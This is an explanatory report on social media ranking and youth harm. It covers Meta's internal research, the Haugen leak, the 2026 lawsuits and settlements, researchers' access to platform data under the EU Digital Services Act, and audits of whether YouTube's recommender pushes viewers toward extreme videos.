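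Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who led safety and well-being work at Instagram from 2020 to 2023, testified that it was "generally pretty difficult" to make safety changes that might noticeably reduce growth or daily use. Former colleagues from other parts of the company gave similar testimony. Most had left before the lawsuit, and some had become public critics of Meta, but they spoke under oath and Meta's lawyers could question them.

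Written findings also created a legal risk, because what a company knew can decide a court case. A firm can truthfully deny knowing about a danger it has never studied, but once it has studied the danger, it may have to explain why it didn't warn people. Staff at Meta understood this when they planned a study of 4,000 American teenagers in 2023. One of them objected to a catchy acronym because it would sound "more interesting when/if it leaks". The study went ahead only after senior leaders had settled a dispute over its legal implications.

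### The Haugen leak and its effect on research

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on the civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and related problems. Facebook broke up the team after the 2020 presidential election. Before she left in May 2021, Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, where any employee could read much of the research. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Journal began publishing stories on 13 September, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

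One person searched for and collected the documents, so they overrepresent the subjects she was looking for and the memos that staff wrote to persuade one another. But newspapers published enough of them for Meta to respond in detail. Meta mostly addressed what the studies meant and did not call the documents forgeries.

In October 2021, soon after the leak, Facebook told employees that it was making some internal discussion groups on safety private to reduce further leaks, according to The New York Times. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former employees had given Congress evidence that Meta also changed its policy on research into sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after the leak. According to the employees, the company advised researchers to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege could protect their communications, or to describe their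 findings more vaguely. Meta said that the employees had used a few examples to construct a false narrative, and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division alone.

Meta continued to study harm. In 2022 it surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of those in the United States agreed that social media can be addictive. In 2023, besides following the 4,000 teenagers, it surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries about losing control over their use. The school districts' lawyers write that Meta has never disclosed the results of either 2023 study. Access to the research certainly changed. The research may also have become less frank, and some studies may never have begun, but a court would find no documents about studies that nobody proposed.

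### What lawsuits brought out

The leak helped start the lawsuits that later exposed more documents. After the Journal's articles, a group of state attorneys general investigated Meta, and 29 states sued it in federal court in 2023, as Ortutay recounts. Before an American civil trial, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. The results often stay sealed until lawyers quote them in filings and a judge decides that the company's interest in secrecy is too weak to justify keeping them sealed.

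The November 2025 brief became public this way. Meta asked the court to strike the documents it cited, and Stone said that the school districts were relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". He said he objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, not to unsealing itself. In March 2026, the plaintiffs filed partially unsealed versions of some of Meta's documents, according to the docket of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to keep material in her order secret merely because Meta called it confidential or proprietary.

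Discovery can produce evidence that a leak cannot, such as sworn testimony. Asked under oath whether Meta knew that "problematic use", meaning compulsive use, was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, Zuckerberg said yes.

The filings also contain some evidence about ranking itself. According to one internal document, switching from a chronological Facebook feed to a ranked one increased daily time in the app by 40%. An employee wrote that optimizing for visits "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". According to another document, bullying, self-harm and violent content was more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. That comparison is based on what teenagers saw, and some of the gap may come from what their friends post or what they look for rather than from ranking.

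### Verdicts and settlements

The first verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found against Meta on 24 March, according to Common Dreams. The state had sued over Meta's failure to protect children from sexual predators, which has little to do with how a feed ranks posts. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. On 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost. Meta and YouTube had both appealed by mid-July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

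The states' case went to trial in Oakland in August. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had first denied Meta's request for a ruling without a trial (summary judgment) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Meta had argued that its denials that its products were addictive could not be false, because the standard diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction. It also argued that the science was too uncertain for its executives to have knowingly lied. The judge replied that an ordinary listener might take the denials to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively. She cited internal documents that could lead a jury to find this untrue, including one from 2019 that called addiction "common" on Instagram.

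At that stage, she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting the motion and ask whether a reasonable jury could agree with that side, so she did not decide that the denials were false. She had already narrowed the case, partly because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. The states could argue that Meta had acted unfairly only in its appearance-altering filters, its tools for limiting time and Instagram's support for multiple accounts, and not in its ranking objective.

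Meta settled on 26 August, while Mosseri was on the witness stand and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Meta also promised age checks, stronger parental controls and limits on content about eating disorders and self-harm.

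Several of the other terms resemble ideas Meta's staff had developed years earlier. The table combines the history in the school districts' brief with the settlement terms Ortutay lists.

| Idea | First proposed or tested | What Meta launched | Share of users who turned it on | What Meta agreed to for minors in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide like counts | 2019 | Optional setting, 2021 | 0.72% | Limits on like counts |
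| Silence notifications | 2017 | Optional "Quiet Mode", 2023 | 0.26% | No push notifications during weekday school hours |
| Prompt people to stop | 2021 | Optional "Take a Break", 2021 | 0.45% | Pauses and a hard cap on daily time |

The low figures in the fourth column are unsurprising. Meta's staff had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use Take a Break, because people rarely change default settings. A protection that is on by default can reach nearly everyone, so it would also have reduced engagement more. The settlement therefore mainly required Meta to extend existing protections to more teenagers. None of the terms in the table changes what the ranking maximizes.

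Some critics thought the settlement was too lenient on Meta. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). The maximum payment to the 47 states is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

A second Los Angeles trial, planned for the autumn, would have put the claims of two more teenagers, one from Mississippi and one from Illinois, before one jury. TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers weeks before the trial, Meta settled at the end of October, and Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the case. There was no verdict, and the terms are confidential, according to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* Snap announced its deals while lawyers were still choosing the jury, according to Law360's *Snap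 Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, told Bansal that the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. That is plausible, but a company with a good defence may also settle to avoid an unpredictable jury, a large award or bad publicity. A settlement can also keep evidence from the public, since documents that lawyers planned to show at trial may remain sealed.

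A verdict establishes more, because jurors hear both sides and reach a conclusion. But jurors decide what happened to one person, while scientists study a population. Under California law, jurors need only find it more likely than not that a company's negligence was a substantial factor in the person's harm. An expert for the school districts cites research in which teenagers who used social media for three to six hours a day had a 60% higher risk of anxiety, depression and similar problems. If 10 in 100 comparable teenagers would have such problems without that use, 16 in 100 would have them with it. Even if social media caused the whole difference, it would account for 6 of those 16 cases, or 37.5%, and nobody could tell from the statistics which six.

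A jury also sees evidence about the individual, such as medical records and testimony about when the problems began. It may therefore be right to blame a platform for one teenager's illness even if most heavy users who fall ill would have become ill without it. For the same reason, a verdict about one young woman is weak evidence of how often platforms cause such harm. The companies' appeals won't provide that evidence either, because appeal courts mainly review whether the trial judge applied the law correctly.

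## Why could outside researchers not measure the effects sooner?

Leaks and lawsuits reveal only evidence that a company has already collected. University researchers wanted to measure the effects of ranking for themselves, but platforms held nearly all the necessary data and mostly decided who could use it and for what.

### Exposure logs, ranking rules and random variation

To estimate how a ranking objective affects people, a researcher needs a log of what the platform showed each person and a record of the ranking rules used at the time. The ranking also has to vary at random, so that people with different feeds are otherwise alike.

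Outsiders could usually see how many people had shared a public post, but not how many had seen it. Imagine a political party that publishes a calm post, which gets 1,000 shares, and a hostile one, which gets 2,000. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Calm post | Hostile post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ranking favours the hostile post | 50,000 viewers, 2% share it | 100,000 viewers, 2% share it |
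| Readers favour the hostile post | 50,000 viewers, 2% share it | 50,000 viewers, 4% share it |

The share counts are the same either way, which was a problem for the outside studies of Polish and American party pages after Facebook's 2018 change because they relied on those counts.

With an exposure log, researchers could distinguish the two cases, but they still would not know why the ranking favoured a post. The cause might be the weight on comments, or the page's followers might use Facebook more. A dated record of the ranking rules helps to narrow down the cause, but Reuning and colleagues had none when they studied the Republican parties' gain in shares.

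Platforms create random variation every day in their A/B tests, but outside researchers had to create their own, for instance by recruiting volunteers to switch between the feeds an app already offers. They could rarely recruit enough people to detect an uncommon harm. Other researchers ran audits with automated accounts, which could not be used to measure effects on people's moods or opinions.

### Access given and withdrawn

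Facebook restricted outside access to its data soon after it changed its ranking. In March 2018, two months after the MSI announcement, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, which an academic had collected through a personality quiz app. In April, Facebook tightened its rules for outside software. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the years before the scandal as a "Wild West" of scraping (automated copying of web pages) and private agreements, and the years since as a contraction.

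In April 2018 Facebook also promised academics a safer way to get its data, through a new body called Social Science One. The main dataset, which came out in early 2020, covered links that people had shared on Facebook. Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could pick out an individual. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook published in August 2021. That September the company admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, the ones whose political leanings it could not identify. It apologized and blamed a technical error.

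The dataset's size did not prevent this error. If politically engaged users made up half the population and got 10% of their news from unreliable sites, while everyone else got 2%, the true average would be 6%. The dataset would give 10%, and adding another hundred million engaged users would not change that. The error might not affect comparisons among engaged users, but it would affect any estimate for Americans in general.

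Facebook's terms of service restricted researchers who collected data without its help. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension scraped data without permission and collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but an agency official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed for good-faith research in the public interest.

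AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin, ran a project that examined ranking more directly. About 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that recorded which posts appeared in their Instagram feeds, so the group could compare what accounts had posted with what their followers saw. AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July 2021 after Facebook objected that it broke Instagram's terms. Marsh, who works for AlgorithmWatch, and Seiling write in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) that Facebook threatened the group. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

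Researchers then lost two of their standard tools. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked reactions to public posts, in 2024. Meta's replacement includes view counts, but researchers have to apply to use it. TikTok also has an interface for researchers, which Goanta and Iamnitchi call "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

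Privacy is a good reason to guard exposure logs, since a list of everything a person has seen can reveal their politics, health or sexuality. Facebook also had reason to be cautious about academics after one supplied data to Cambridge Analytica. But privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold public posts, and X was selling access to them for $5,000 a month while turning researchers away. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports the same complaint from Katrin Weller, a German data researcher, who noted that platforms said academics would handle sensitive data carelessly but regularly sold the same data to customers.

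Better access to these sources would have produced more descriptive research, but probably few causal estimates. CrowdTangle, the Social Science One data and the volunteers' browsers recorded what happened under whatever ranking the company was using, without random variation. The main exception was a group of experiments that Meta helped academics run during the 2020 US election.

### How missing evidence can protect a company

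Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, think the shortage of evidence sustains itself. Their paper *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025) opens with Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* recounts that technology companies delayed for years before giving the coroner data about her last months. If a coroner investigating one death had to wait that long, researchers had little chance of getting similar records for thousands of living teenagers.

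The University of Cambridge's account of the paper describes a cycle in which companies release a product to huge numbers of people and look for problems afterwards. They spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who have a fraction of the money and little of the data. Good causal evidence therefore arrives late or never. Without that evidence, governments find it harder to justify regulation, and companies that face no regulation have less reason to pay for research. The products also change weekly or even daily, so a study can be out of date before it is finished.

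Meta's record fits this description in some respects. The company stopped Project Mercury, which was designed to measure cause and effect, then criticized its own Instagram surveys for not doing so, and later cited the uncertainty of the science in court. But a company can benefit from uncertainty without having planned it, and Meta did support the election experiments. Some of the delay also comes from the difficulty of measuring these effects, since interference would be as much of a problem for a well-funded university team as it was for Facebook.

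### Acting on less evidence

Orben and Matias want to start by collecting complaints. Governments or charities would set up public registries of digital harms, like those where people report polluted rivers or car crashes. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, describes a "Bad if true" list built from such reports. Scientists would use the list to decide what to study, and companies would be warned of possible problems. A harm could be listed before it was proven, and would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in.

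A registry might have gathered parents' complaints about disturbing cartoons on YouTube before the BBC reported on them in 2017, because parents can recognize a disturbing video. It would have been less useful for gathering complaints about Facebook's ranking formula, since users cannot tell whether a new weight on comments has made their feed slightly more hostile. The number of reports would also be a poor measure of how common a harm is, because it would rise with publicity and nobody would know how many unaffected people had not filed a report.

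Orben and Matias's second proposal, "minimum viable evidence", would let panels lower the amount of proof needed before testing a remedy. Orben says designers and scientists now often have to show that a technology causes harm before they may test a way of making it safer. The panels could consist of people affected by the product, ordinary citizens, or experts convened to make a quick assessment (a "science court"). The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests. Companies can now delay action by withholding their data, and this rule would reverse that incentive.

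Researchers would then test remedies while still investigating causes. This can be sensible, since a test of a remedy can also provide evidence about the cause. When Facebook tested a smaller downstream MSI boost, for example, it found a way to reduce the spread of false content and learned that the boost had been contributing to it. But a successful remedy does not always reveal the cause. A limit on late-night use might help teenagers sleep even if exam stress had been keeping them awake.

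Looser standards of evidence produce more false alarms. If researchers examined 100 suspected harms, of which 20 were real, they might detect 10 of the real ones under a strict standard and wrongly flag 4 of the others. Under a loose standard, they might detect 18 and wrongly flag 24.

| Standard | Real harms detected | Real harms missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 4 |
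| Loose | 18 | 2 | 24 |

The loose standard catches 8 more real harms but also raises 20 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a real harm is more than two and a half times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Acting on a false alarm does little damage if the action is a month's trial of a different default setting, but a national ban affects millions of people for years.

*From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to worry about mistaken restrictions. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., although research suggested that the law had no effect. Mansfield and colleagues also criticize Australia's November 2024 decision to ban social media accounts for under-16s, which they think may rest on a misreading of the research. Restrictions can also do harm, since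 smaller studies suggest that social media improves well-being in some minority groups, including LGBT people, and age checks bring privacy and security risks. The World Happiness Report (2026) similarly warns of unintended harm when governments act on overstated evidence.

These examples are reasons not to pass laws on weak evidence, but Orben and Matias propose lowering the threshold for starting a test. A trial of the Korean curfew in a few cities might have spared the country ten years of an ineffective law. However, a government under political pressure could still treat an entry on a "Bad if true" list as proof and skip the test.

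### A legal right to data in Europe

The European Union has tried to deal with the lack of data by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It covers research into "systemic risks", which include illegal content and damage to elections, children or mental health. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) and Marsh and Seiling explain the two kinds of access:

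| | Public data | Non-public data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In effect since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without a university post | Researchers at a research institution who pass a regulator's vetting |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based, usually Ireland |
| Main conditions | Disclose funding and protect personal data | The same, and publish the results free of charge |

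Regulators have 80 working days to rule on a request for non-public data or explain a delay. The platform can then ask for changes, but it should not be able to refuse just because the data are commercially valuable. A regulator can protect privacy by requiring researchers to analyse the data on a secure system without taking a copy away.

Enforcement has concentrated on public data. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling describe the decision, which American congressional Republicans published in January 2026. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X rejected researchers outside the EU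 on data protection grounds, although the law does not require researchers to live in the EU. It also sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

The Commission also ruled that X could not use its terms of service to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data. That would give a group like AlgorithmWatch a stronger legal position today, although a volunteer's personalized feed may not count as public. According to Bruns, platforms still disagree about which data counts as public.

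In another set of conference notes, Bruns reports that X had rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok had approved about the same share. Approval does not guarantee usable data, however, and in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access. The Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on 30 November 2026, but its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* lists only easier reporting of illegal content and better handling of complaints. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that the wider investigation continues, including into the lack of an effective outside tool for monitoring elections in real time.

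Non-public data matter more for measuring the effects of ranking, but progress on access to them has been slower. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including data security and its justification for requesting the data. The regulator did not accept the team's proof that they worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of its official languages.

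The researchers mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start. They also accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. But their team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure and still failed on many points, so others will find it hard too.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported from Weller's talk that regulators had not yet approved any.

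An approved request could supply much of the data outsiders have lacked. Platforms are supposed to include documentation, such as logs of changes, and researchers have also asked for A/B test results, which would give them random variation. But Article 40 doesn't give researchers a right to a new experiment. If a platform never compared two rankings, or compared them only on clicks and viewing time, researchers cannot learn from its records how the ranking affected users' mood or politics. Researchers gained this legal route to non-public data more than thirteen years after YouTube switched to watch time and nearly eight years after Facebook switched to MSI.

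## Did YouTube's recommender lead viewers to extreme videos?

Researchers began testing YouTube's recommender years before Europe gave them a legal way to get its data. They used public comments, automated accounts and the browsers of paid volunteers. Most were testing the claim, popularized by Zeynep Tufekci in 2018, that YouTube leads people to increasingly extreme videos.

The claim has two parts. People who follow recommendations watch more extreme videos than they would otherwise have chosen, and the difference grows the longer they keep following. Let R(n) be how extreme the nth video is when a viewer follows recommendations, and C(n) how extreme it would be if the same viewer chose without them. Then:

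higher level: R(n) − C(n) is above zero on average

escalation: R(n) − C(n) grows as n grows

The recommender's effect is hard to measure because nobody can see what a viewer would have watched on the same evening without it. If YouTube shows extreme videos only to people who would have found just as many by themselves, the recommender isn't leading them to extreme videos.

### Commenters who moved to the far right

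*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, sorted 349 channels into established media and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, while the alt-right promoted them openly. The researchers then used more than 72 million comments dating back to 2006 to see whether people moved between the groups.

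Of the people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder communities and could be found again in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had commented on an alt-right video. The share was around 5% among people who had commented only on media channels. About 40% of the alt-right's commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder communities.

This is good evidence that people moved, but a comment doesn't show how the commenter reached the video. Some may have moved because there was more to watch. Alt-right channels published relatively little before 2016, even though several of the most popular ones existed by 2013.

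The team collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five suggested channels, the simulated viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries. With suggested videos, the feature Tufekci had complained about, the viewer came across one about once in 2,000 tries.

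Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev drew the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Extremism*, posted in December 2019. They argued that the recommender steered viewers away from radical channels and toward mainstream news. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, a 2022 preprint by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues that borrows Tufekci's title, compares the two results. It reports that about 5% of the paths in Ribeiro's data led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with 16% in Ledwich and Zaitsev's data, where 11% led to the left and 5% to the right.

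So the two teams disagreed even though their figures for the right were about the same. A recommender can send 5% of moderate viewers to extreme channels while sending a much larger share of extreme viewers to moderate ones. A path to the extremes then exists even though most of the traffic goes toward the mainstream, and researchers can reach different conclusions depending on which of these they ask about.

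### Automated accounts

Both teams recorded what YouTube shows to someone with no viewing history, which may differ from what it shows to a committed partisan. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues therefore gave 100,000 automated accounts a viewing history. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times. They scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on the politics of the Twitter users who had shared them.

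The recommender quickly began to match the accounts' politics. For very right accounts, the first video on the homepage was also very right 65.5% of the time. But there was little escalation. Over 20 steps, the average score of the very right videos that these accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the equivalent for very left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79. Very right videos became more common for very right accounts, but most of that increase came at the first step, when the accounts moved from a randomly chosen video to one that YouTube picked.

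The preprint had reported slightly larger shifts, from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left, and concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical" content. The published paper says the increases are too small to matter much. It gives more weight to recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel.

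The 36% and 2.5% figures are consistent, though the first sounds much worse. If each video on a trail has a 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. The list is also broad, since it includes socialists and religious conservatives as well as followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory.

A French audit found a strong tilt toward the political extremes with hardly any escalation. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran more than 12,000 automated sessions in YouTube's French news section between 17 January and 10 April 2022, during the presidential campaign. Each session began with no history, played one news video and let autoplay choose four more. Of the 1.31 million recommendations they recorded, 444,116 were for far-left political figures and 150,927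 for far-right ones. Centrists received 643, the moderate left 480 and the moderate right 292. The exact totals are uncertain because the paper's statistical models include far fewer recommendations for the extremes, about 88,000 and 15,000, but moderates received far fewer than the extremes in either count.

The imbalance was there at the first step and grew only slightly afterwards. Figeac and colleagues see it as a bias built into the system, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design whether it simply reflects what politicians had uploaded. Only two centrist channels were among the 1,000 sources YouTube recommended most. The researchers also classified politicians by party, not by what they said in a video. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the most prominent politician they classified as far-left, won about 22% of the vote that April, so many French viewers would not consider his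 videos extreme.

### What real viewers clicked on

Automated accounts follow recommendations whether or not a person would, so researchers have used records from volunteers' computers to find out how often people follow them. A 2021 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues covered more than 300,000 people between 2016 and 2019. According to Haroon's preprint, about a third of views of extreme videos came from a suggestion beside another video, and 8.5% came from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little evidence that the recommender was driving attention to radical content, but their records included only what people had opened, not what YouTube had offered them.

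For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the YouTube viewing of 1,181 Americans from 21 July to 31 December 2020 and save the suggestions on each page. They used experts' lists to identify 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and 290 "extremist" channels, many of them white supremacist.

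Chen and colleagues also gave "rabbit hole" a precise meaning. They started with every visit in which someone followed a recommendation to a listed channel, then added three more conditions:

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
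| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They subscribed to no other channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By this definition, rabbit holes were rare but not negligible. YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, and 3% of them would be 7.5 million people. Most of them probably watched very little extremist video, since participants who saw an extremist video but subscribed to no extremist channel averaged 0.04 minutes of such videos a week.

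Most of the viewing came from a small group who had sought it out. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, such as from links on other social networks. Attitudes that participants had expressed in a 2018 survey also strongly predicted their viewing. According to the researchers' model, a person with the lowest score for hostility toward women would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week, and a person with the highest would watch 383.

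### Counterfactual bots

Neither an audit nor a browsing record can supply both halves of the comparison. Imagine two viewers, and score their videos from 0 for neutral upward for more partisan:

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score when following only recommendations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average score of the viewer's own choices | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Effect of relying on the recommender | 0.06 more partisan | 0.08 less partisan |

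An audit with automated accounts gives only the top row, where the two viewers look the same, and a browsing record gives only the middle row. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to produce both.

The researchers began with the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. From these they chose 125 runs of 120 consecutive videos, each watched by one person. Of these runs, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees.

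For each run, they set up four automated accounts, which all watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three instead followed fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one chose at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and one chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated the procedure up to three times for each run, because YouTube gives different suggestions even to identical accounts. They ran the experiment in early 2023.

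The person's own choices were on average more partisan than any of the three rule-based paths. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, so relying on the recommender had the largest moderating effect on the most partisan people's viewing. In a statistical model, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap with the top-suggestion account by about 0.003, so 20 such videos would widen it by 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 across all videos. The gap did not grow or shrink as the accounts went further, which is evidence against escalation.

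In a second experiment, accounts copied a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar suggestions within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, although a few were still on the homepage after 90.

This is the best causal evidence about what the recommender shows people, but "the person's own choices" include choices among recommendations. The panel members were using YouTube in the ordinary way, so they found some of those videos through the recommender. The experiment compares a person choosing among recommendations, searches and links with a machine that takes the first option or a random one. It does not compare YouTube with and without a recommender.

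The difference matters if suggestions are mixed. Suppose 3 of the 30 suggestions beside a video are far-right. An account that picks at random will choose one of them 10% of the time, but a viewer who is looking for such videos can choose one every time. The recommender would make the random account's viewing less extreme while still supplying the other viewer with far-right videos.

### Whether the videos changed opinions

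An extreme recommendation might not change anyone's mind. To test this, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people between June 2021 and May 2024. In the first three, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four real YouTube videos. For some participants, three of the four videos in each set took the same side as the one they had just watched, and for others, two took each side.

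The slanted suggestions raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but their opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, most differences in opinion were too small to distinguish from zero, and the largest clear one was 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the researchers detected no difference between the two.

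These experiments are useful partly because Liu and colleagues set the slant themselves, so the findings do not depend on how YouTube's recommender worked in a particular year. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and the people Tufekci worried about might have watched for years. The researchers also excluded subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism on ethical grounds. They say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

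Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs, and collected their YouTube histories for the year between. The 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme had watched videos with 6.8% more angry language than the 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. But angry language in the first group's videos fell by roughly 30% over the year, and if their viewing had been escalating, it should have risen. The histories do not show which videos YouTube had recommended, and people who are becoming more extreme may look for angrier videos.

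### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "extreme". Ribeiro and colleagues reserved it for the alt-right. Chen and colleagues included Joe Rogan among their alternative channels, and his podcast made up 21.8% of the time participants spent on them. Other researchers studied nonpolitical content. Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, simulated casual browsing and found that young children were likely to come across disturbing videos after starting from harmless ones. He also found that pseudoscience turned up more often in search results than in recommendations. A finding that YouTube rarely recommends white supremacists therefore doesn't address the complaints about children's cartoons that began in 2017.

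Researchers also draw different conclusions from automated accounts, which have no preferences. An account that always takes the next suggestion can show that a path exists, but not how many people take it. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concludes that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". This is compatible with Chen's finding that only 3% of people followed such a pathway in about five months.

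The dates of the data matter even more. YouTube began reducing recommendations of borderline videos in January 2019, and most of the research came later:

| Study | Viewing or comments from | Recommendations recorded in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Callaghan and colleagues | None | 2013 or earlier |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 2006 to 2018 | May to July 2019 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016 to 2019 | None |
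| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | July to December 2020 |
| Haroon and colleagues | None | 2022 or earlier |
| Figeac and colleagues | None | January to April 2022 |
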